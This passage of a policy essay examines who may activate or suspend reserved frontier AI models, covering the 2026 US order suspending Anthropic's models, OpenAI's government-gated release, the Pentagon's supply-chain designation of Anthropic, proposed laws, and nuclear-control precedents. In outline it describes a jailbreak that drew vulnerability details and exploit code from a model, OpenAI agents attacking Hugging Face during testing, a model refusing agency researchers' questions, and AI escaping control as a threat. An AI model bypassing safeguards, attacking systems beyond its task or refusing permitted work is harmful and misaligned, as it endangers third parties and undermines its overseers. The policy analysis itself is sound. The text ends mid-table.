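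The Congressional Research Service sees several possible gaps in a voluntary scheme. Major developers might refuse to join, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal computers would also become a target because they would hold sensitive details about the strongest models. For up to a month, the government could be the only outside user of a model more capable than anything its opponents have. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives reasons to fear such exclusive access, whether a company or a head of state has it.

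### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to defenders in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

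The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

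The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration issued the order only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official quoted in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* also blamed the company's response. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

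Anthropic later published more of its evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but the results are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both Anthropic's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

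The department lifted its controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and both models were available again the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days had passed since the withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new filter to satisfy the government. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often.

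The order also weakened security by preventing the defenders in Project Glasswing from using Mythos 5 for two weeks, although it did not affect Anthropic's older models. If a serious attack had begun during that time, the government would have been withholding the company's best defensive model because of a weakness in the public version.

### An export law applied to an AI model

The Commerce Department has not published its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict transfers of sensitive goods and technology. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without public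 consultation. It had sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no government had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible but finds a difficulty in each version. The model's weights are clearly technology, but they stay on the company's servers when customers use the model, so a rule about weights would cover foreign employees but not ordinary users. The rule might instead apply to what the model writes, such as instructions for a cyberattack. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that such outputs do not exist until somebody asks for them. A user who has not asked has only "potential access", which the department has said does not count as a release. A third version would treat any remote use of the model as an export. But in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend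 export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Nationality is also a poor test for activating an AI reserve. Taken literally, the June order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a foreign engineer defending an American hospital. The department used this test because export law was available and it had no statute dealing directly with dangerous AI models.

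### Approval customer by customer

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. According to Quartz (2026), the White House offices for cyber security and for science and technology asked the company to stagger the release so that the government could test the model first. OpenAI started with about 20 partners on 26 June. In a memo reported by The Information, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that officials would approve access "customer by customer" until the preview ended. OpenAI used softer words in a public statement, quoted by Fortune (2026), which described a limited preview, at the government's request, for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

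Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Altman said OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and said the government had given it a green light. A White House official denied this in a statement carried by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

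The denial is hard to reconcile with what other officials and executives said. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* records Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". On 17 July CNBC cited two people who said the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from both companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays that report and gives the programme's name as Gold Eagle. The White House answered that participation was voluntary. Two unnamed sources would be weak evidence on their own, but Altman's memo and Lutnick's letter about trusted partners describe the same practice.

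Whoever controls the list of partners decides which hospitals and power companies get protection first. Officials may well be better placed to decide this than a developer choosing among its customers. They could put a rural hospital ahead of a large bank. But if officials do not admit to making the choice, a hospital left off the list will not know whom to ask.

Controlling the list also did not restrict OpenAI's own use of the model. Officials had spent weeks considering which outsiders could use GPT-5.6, but the attack on Hugging Face, two days after the public release, came from OpenAI's tests.

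The order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the administration had finished it and would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the framework still unpublished on 13 October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

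### Criticism and the government's answer

Few of the critics object to the government having power over dangerous models. Anthropic's statement on the June order accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The critics complain that officials used their power without any such process.

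The administration had not published a threshold for blocking a model, a deadline for lifting a block, or a procedure for appeal. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only. Under Ackerman's escalating vote, a president could act alone for at most two weeks. The June order lasted longer than that and had no published expiry date.

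Without a published standard, political motives are also hard to rule out. The order came while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that he had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The James Madison Institute, which prefers voluntary testing, warns that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a tool of political power for later administrations. "Inevitably" is too strong, but the June order gave officials a way to hurt a company they disliked, whether or not that was why they issued it.

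The administration responds that it has not created a licensing system. It says that companies choose whether to share their models, and that the June order was a last resort against a company that had refused to fix a known weakness. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back, so Anthropic was not the only company to face pressure. Both companies' models reached the public within weeks. A defender of secrecy could also argue that publishing the benchmark would help a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

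The claim that cooperation is voluntary became less convincing after 12 June, because every developer had seen what could happen to a company that refused. Anthropic itself promised the government broader early access to its models and their safeguards when it announced Fable 5's return. Urgency is a better argument, since officials could not have waited months for a hearing if the Amazon technique had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed. But urgency does not explain why they gave Anthropic no written reasons or why no one independent reviewed the decision afterwards. An urgent order could take effect immediately and lapse after a few days unless a judge reviewed the evidence and confirmed it.

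Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop an administration that tried to impose licensing without authority from Congress. That may be true of a formal licensing system, but it was little protection in June, when Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated with the department instead of waiting for a court to rule on the order. A company that loses sales every day has a strong reason to settle, so an order with a weak legal basis can still be effective.

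The companies could supply part of the missing standard. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon technique is right, the technique would score low on the first point, since weaker models could do the same. With such a scale, the government and the company could at least have argued about the same measurements. Officials would still need their own testers, because the developers would be grading the faults in their own products.

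### When a developer refuses a use

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company's model to do more. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in later talks Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes.

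The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Such a designation lets the department bar a supplier's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts have so far disagreed.

On 27 August a federal court in California struck down the first designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise military systems, and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit that description. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court also found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy. This finding is the strongest support for the charge of political motives, because the judge had examined the record.

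On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers interference by "any person", and the majority held that the supplier need not have bad intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

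According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found no link between the second designation and Anthropic's public advocacy. The majority also accepted that the department had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but treated this as a harmless error. In mid-November, the California judge's injunction against the first designation was still in force. The second designation also remained in force while Anthropic contested the appeals court's ruling.

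The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government may now be able to use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. That would give it considerable leverage over a developer, but not the power to compel one. The Pentagon stopped buying Claude and began looking for other suppliers, but it did not obtain Claude on its own terms. Switching suppliers works when several companies sell similar models, but not when only one company has the system that an emergency requires.

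The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about timing. A defender who has given an AI system control of a hospital's network cannot risk it stopping halfway because its developer disapproves of the next step, so the parties would need to settle the permitted uses before an emergency. Anthropic's position also has some merit, because a developer that can refuse is one of the few obstacles to a government turning a powerful system on its own citizens. A law could let the government overrule a developer for a named defensive task while preserving the developer's right to refuse any other task.

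The government may also need the work of a company's engineers after taking its model. A model trained to refuse to break into computers might refuse to enter the hospitals' networks, even if officials ordered it to. Somebody would have to retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the company's engineers are the people who know how. If the company had refused to cooperate because it thought the model unsafe, the government would be forcing those engineers to do work they believed could harm patients.

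### Proposals for firmer rules

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whose department is still in litigation with Anthropic. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI, so its recommendations are due about 1 February 2027.

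The group's instructions are relevant to an AI reserve because they make Clayton responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", a phrase quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* (SI stands for superintelligence). The group will also review how agencies learn of breaches and other AI failures. However, Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* notes that the group's charter calls for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. If the group stays within those authorities, it will rely on powers such as export control, which Congress did not design for this purpose.

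In Congress, the main bill on the strongest models is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing catastrophic risk, with duties that vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The government would learn more about a held-back model through these duties, but they do not settle who may activate it.

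A different bill, from October, would set conditions for stopping a model rather than for activating one. A Persian-language Mehr News article, relaying Reuters and Politico, gives its terms. The government could stop the release or use of a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent assessors who found an immediate danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have to ask a judge for an order, since no department could suspend a model on its own authority.

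This bill would supply much of what was missing in June. It has a published trigger and a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome, as Rossiter's criteria require. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflects proposals the company made earlier in the year, so it is probably closer to what developers want than to what security agencies want. Its weakness is the delay allowed by a 72-hour reporting period, which suits an audit better than an attack that spreads overnight. The bill would need a faster route for a model already causing harm.

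Other proposals also focus on prevention. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would require independent audits of covered models before release. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for ideas such as mandatory kill switches, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government.

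States may act sooner. In California, a report of 18 November recommended emergency shutdown orders. These could apply to two of the most important developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have their headquarters in the state. A federal law could override such orders, depending on its wording. They would be more likely to survive under Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act, which would override only less strict state laws, than under the original, which aimed to replace varying state rules with uniform national standards.

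### Who could order a release

Almost all of these rules and proposals are about stopping a model. Suppose the company in the hospital case wants to keep its model in reserve, but the government thinks patients will die unless the model acts. The NSA's director could designate the model as a covered frontier model, and the Commerce Department could restrict foreigners' access to it. Under the October bill, a judge could order the company to shut it down. None of these powers would let the officials make the company start it.

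Executive Order 14409 comes closest in a little-noticed provision that tells CISA, the federal cyber security agency, to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities gain access to defensive tools, including covered models "where appropriate". CISA can offer this help, but the developer can still decline to supply the model and the hospital can decline to use it. CISA's binding directives under the order apply to civilian federal systems, not to private hospitals.

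If the hospitals did not answer, a willing company would risk prosecution by entering their computers. The order prioritises prosecuting anyone who uses AI to enter a computer without authorisation, and contains no exception for rescuers. It also does not name anyone who could authorise the engineers to enter while the attack was spreading.

Without a statute, the president's legal authority to order the model's activation would be uncertain, as Truman's was when he seized the steel mills. Congress could pass a statute naming the official who may order a private developer to act, the networks the model may enter, and the person who must confirm the order within hours. The hardest provision to draft would cover a developer that refuses because its own tests show the model is unsafe. The government would then be overruling the people who know the model best, so the statute should at least require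 it to hear their evidence first.

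## An international body decides, or no one does

If an American company or official activated a powerful AI system by mistake, the damage might spread to other countries. A program that chases an intruder from machine to machine could follow it into a hospital in Mexico or a power grid in Japan, affecting people who had neither voted for the official nor bought anything from the company. States could respond by holding the activation authority jointly. They could also give it to nobody, either because the system is too dangerous to use or because a legal procedure for using it would tempt people to do so.

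### The case for joint authority

*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) divides the catastrophic risks of advanced AI into destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Bengio argues that societies will flourish alongside the technology only if they treat these risks as global and manage AI as a global public good. A public good benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it, as the eradication of smallpox did.

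The essay is about advanced AI in general, but its first two risks give conflicting reasons about who should control a system held in reserve. The risk from weak actors is a reason to keep the system in few hands, while the risk of concentrated power is a reason not to leave it with one government or company. A joint body is an attempt to address both. The danger of losing control gives other countries a claim to take part, since an escaped defensive AI could harm them even if they had no part in activating it.

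Bengio came closer to the idea of a reserve in an earlier essay, *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He proposed a network of independent, non-profit laboratories in several countries, under multilateral oversight, to prepare defences against rogue AI. With several laboratories, no single government could easily use the work to dominate others. The proposal deals more with research than with command, so the member governments would still need a rule for deciding when to use what the laboratories built.

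### The unilateralist's curse

Joint authority could be useful even if every holder of an AI system were careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, working paper 2013, journal version 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take an action that affects all the others. If each follows their own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is good for the group. This is because the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about the action, and that person is likely to have overestimated its benefits.

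Suppose ten governments and companies each hold a powerful AI system, and all receive the same false alarm. Each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly activating its system, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that at least one activates its system. With twenty holders, that chance rises to 64 per cent. To reduce the combined risk for ten holders to 5 per cent, each would have to reduce its own risk to about half a per cent.

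If all ten instead relied on the same warning service and always erred together, the chance that at least one would act wrongly would be only 5 per cent. For rival governments and companies with separate analysts, the chance would probably fall between these extremes.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares the problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a holder who learns that nine others with similar evidence have declined to act has a reason to doubt their own judgement.

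Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. They consider three ways to apply it, and each has a weakness for an AI reserve.

- The holders can share their evidence and decide together. This takes time, and a government may not want to show its rivals how it detects intrusions.
- A holder who cannot consult the others can demand stronger evidence before acting, as a sensible bidder lowers a bid when there are many rivals. To do this well, it must know roughly how many others could act, and some held-back systems may be secret.
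- A holder can defer to the group or to an established institution even when it disagrees. This fails when the majority is wrong.

A group can also overcorrect by giving every member a veto, which lets the most pessimistic member decide for everyone. If ten states each have a veto and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency, the group has a 40 per cent chance of failing to act.

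The historical evidence for conformity is mixed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, notes the original authors' concession that past experience does not clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. That record is a good reason to protect dissenters and inventors, whose mistakes others can usually correct, but a weaker reason to let one holder activate a system that may damage other countries' power grids before anyone can object.

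### The Baruch Plan

The closest precedent for joint authority is a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. It began with a report by advisers to the State Department, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspectors alone could not stop a state from diverting nuclear material to bombs, so they wanted an international authority to run the dangerous work. Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

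Under Baruch's version, an Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the uranium mines. It would license and inspect the rest. Baruch added penalties for violators, because he wanted "an international law with teeth in it". He also insisted that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to escape those penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after an effective control system was in place.

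Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before working out controls. The Soviet government would not give up its veto in a United Nations where the United States had far more allies, and it did not want a foreign authority running mines and plants on its territory. Stalin's scientists were already working on a bomb, and under Baruch's plan they would have had to stop while the United States still had its own. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations.

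On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never put it into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Baruch's demands on penalties and the veto made it easier for Stalin to refuse, though he might have refused a softer plan too.

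The plan is better evidence about joint custody than about joint activation, because it would have eliminated national bombs and put the means of making them under international control, but would not have set up an international arsenal for emergencies. Still, a similar quarrel over who goes first would be likely with AI. The leading country would want to see controls working before it gave anything up, and the country behind would suspect that the controls were meant to keep it behind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

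The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists. Participants supported international engagement on AI but doubted that the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, would suit it. They noted that governments developed and controlled nuclear technology, while private companies lead AI research and build AI mainly for commercial use.

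### How a joint body would handle an attack

International bodies can sometimes act within days, but an emergency may require a decision within hours. When North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, the Security Council called for a withdrawal the same day and two days later recommended that UN members help the South defend itself. It could do this because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and could not cast a veto. In the hospital case, the intruder might have spread to every ward within two days. A joint body would therefore have to let somebody else authorise action in the first hours, which would return much of the authority to a national official or a company.

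Delay can also be useful. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting pointed out that responding slowly to a nuclear escalation can calm a crisis, partly because it gives diplomats time to talk. Delay may also help when another government could mistake an AI defence for an attack. It is much less likely to help against a program that is already spreading and has nobody directing it.

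Baruch wanted to remove the veto because it would let a guilty state block its own punishment. A veto over activation carries a similar risk, since China or the United States could use it to protect an attack it had launched, but it could also prevent a mistake that only one member recognises. One compromise would be to bar an accused state from voting on its own case. The UN Charter already does this when the Security Council recommends a peaceful settlement of a dispute, but not when it orders enforcement. However, members could abuse this rule by accusing a state in order to remove its vote.

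Cheating would be easier than under Baruch's plan. His authority would have monitored mines and large industrial plants, whereas a state could give the joint body one copy of an AI model and secretly keep another. Inspectors could instead monitor advanced chips and the data centres that house them, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that AI diplomacy has often concerned such hardware. Monitoring hardware would work better for detecting the training of new models than the use of existing ones, because running a model can take far fewer chips than training it.

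Someone would also have to keep the system. The advisers behind the 1946 plan wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would get only some of them and would alert everyone else. Spreading copies of an AI model would instead let any host government seize the whole system, because each copy is complete. Dividing a decryption key among the member states would protect the copies mainly until the system was first used. A single site with international staff would reduce the number of copies, but the host country could seize it.

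Even if the joint body solved these problems, it would probably depend on a national government. A private developer would have to supply the model and keep replacing it, since a year-old model might be too weak to counter an attacker's. The American order of June 2026 barred Anthropic from letting its own foreign employees use Mythos 5, so the company could not have given access to an international body's foreign staff. The United States could therefore disable a joint reserve of American models by withholding the next version.

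### The American and Chinese incident channel

A joint body would most need the agreement of the United States and China, which have so far agreed mainly to talk. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided in May 2026 to begin an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials held the first session in September during trade talks in the United States, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session.

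When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced that they would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the White House's uses "super intelligence".

The channel was announced as a means of communication, and neither statement gives anyone authority over the other country's AI systems. The channel could still make activation safer. If the company's model had to follow the intruder into a Chinese network, American officials could explain beforehand what it would do. They could also ask whether China knew where the intruder came from, though the answer might not be honest. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who calls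 a hotline "a step in the right direction". He warns that if AI agents entered sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

The September statements leave important details open. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks what counts as an incident and who sits at each end of the line. In VOA's report, the China specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, so American officials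 would have had nothing to report during that time.

Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides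 would negotiate them.

Officials scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that session took place. Before the Shenzhen summit, the leaders were still trying to set up the hotline.

None of this suggests that joint activation authority is close. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". An incident channel requires much less of either country, because each keeps its own systems and the right to decide.

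### The case against any activation authority

Some critics of advanced AI would prefer that nobody had a system to activate. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called on lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt. They argue that developers do not know how to give a superhuman AI the goals they intend, so such a system would kill everyone, no matter who built it or why. If they are right, no evidence of an attack could justify activating a superhuman AI, because the AI would be more dangerous than almost any attacker.

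A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 also called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that development could proceed safely, and strong public support for it. Somebody would have to judge whether those conditions had been met, so the ban would not be absolute.

These proposals concern systems more capable than the company's model in the hospital case, and their supporters say little about emergency reserves. The claim that a lawful route to activation would invite its use can be traced more clearly to emergency law. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in an area from which the army had excluded people of Japanese ancestry. Justice Robert Jackson argued in dissent that an unconstitutional military order lasts no longer than the emergency, but that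 a court ruling in its favour creates a principle that "lies about like a loaded weapon".

A law on activating AI could have a similar effect. Once a statute named the official in charge, agencies would have a reason to buy a system, train staff to use it and ask for money to keep it ready. Officials facing a doubtful case could then present activation as a normal procedure. This fear is reasonable because American presidents have kept dozens of national emergencies in force under a law that Congress meant as a restraint.

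The usual reply is that without a rule, someone will improvise. In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), the lawyer Alan Dershowitz argued similarly that officials who believed torture would reveal a bomb's location would use it whatever the law said, and that it would be better to make them ask a judge for a warrant. His critics answered that warrants would make torture respectable and therefore more common.

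There is already some evidence of improvisation with AI, such as the American government's use of export law to block Anthropic's models in June 2026. An engineer who can start a model while patients are dying may be just as unwilling to wait for a legislature. If the law forbids activation but leaves the model and the credentials in place, there is no lawful procedure for starting the model, but people with access will still be tempted to start it.

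A ban is therefore more convincing if it also prevents anyone from keeping the system. Developers would have to delete the model or never train it, and inspectors would need a way to verify that. Even then, people would know how to build another, a problem that Jonathan Schell and Thomas Schelling debated about abolished nuclear arsenals. It is also too late to keep models like Mythos out of use altogether, because defenders already rely on them to repair software.

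A narrower prohibition could apply to actions that nobody can reliably stop or reverse, such as releasing a program that copies itself across other people's networks. No official would have advance permission to take such an action, and a legislature would have to pass a law authorizing it after an attack had begun. The delay might allow the attack to do more damage. But the people who wanted to release the program would have to defend their plan in public, including the claim that they could stop the program.

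## What evidence is enough, and whether the decision can wait

Whoever holds the activation authority will usually have to use it before the evidence is complete. In the hospital case, the company's analysts might suspect an AI attack within an hour, have good evidence of one within a day, and learn who was behind it only months later. Lawmakers or the company can prepare by deciding beforehand what should trigger activation and how likely an attack must be to justify it.

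### Four kinds of trigger

An observed attack is the most natural trigger, because the system would be responding to harm already happening. But people can mistake an accident for an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in hospitals. In the first minutes, staff could easily have taken the crashes for a cyberattack spreading faster than people could handle. An attacker could also stage a small intrusion to provoke activation, either to study the defensive system or to have that system do the damage.

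A government might instead activate its reserve systems when it observes that a rival has a dangerous capability. This is weaker evidence, because the rival may never use the capability, and uncertain officials may assume the worst. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that policymakers who don't know how much AI weapons will matter may overestimate them for fear of investing too little. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, a mistake that Soviet boasting encouraged. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a few intercontinental missiles. Activation based on a rival's capability could also continue indefinitely, since rivals rarely lose a capability once they have it.

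A formal declaration of emergency has a date and a signature, so courts and voters know whom to hold responsible. But it is not evidence of an attack. The person who signs it may want the powers it brings, as the American record of emergencies suggests, or may delay signing to avoid embarrassment. A declaration is more useful as an extra condition than as the only trigger.

The owner might also activate the system once tests show that it is safe enough. Such tests can indicate how much harm a false activation would probably cause, but not whether an attack is under way. AI systems can also fail in conditions their testers did not try. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that learned from images of forests and then misidentified vehicles in a desert. A developer that wants to release its model can also choose easy tests, and outsiders cannot check the government's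 benchmark for cyber capabilities because it is classified.

Safety evidence also goes out of date, so someone has to keep monitoring the system after its release. The US military's record on this is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But an activation rule that relied on proof of safety would need better monitoring than the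 survey found.

An authority therefore needs evidence about how likely the attack is to be real and how much harm the system would do if it isn't.

### How likely an attack must be

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, F the cost of a false activation and M the cost of a missed one. If the authority activates the system, it risks a false activation, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × F. If it holds back, it risks missing an attack, and the expected cost is *p* × M. Activating is better when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, which rearranges to:

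*p* > F / (F + M)

The probability of an attack needed to justify activation depends only on how harmful a missed attack would be relative to a false activation. If the two would be equally harmful, an attack must be more likely than not. If a missed attack would be four times as harmful, the threshold is 1/5, or 20 per cent. If it would be twenty times as harmful, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

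An alarm is often weaker evidence than the detector's accuracy suggests. Suppose that attacks occur in 1 of every 1,000 periods, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of them but also gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet periods. Over 100,000 periods, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and give false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 quiet periods. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real, so a single alarm would mean about a 9 per cent chance of an attack.

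Suppose there is a second detector, equally accurate and fully independent of the first. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 real alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. If both detectors give an alarm, the chance of an attack is therefore about 91 per cent.

| Harm of a missed attack | Threshold | After one alarm (9%) | After two alarms (91%) |
|---|---|---|---|
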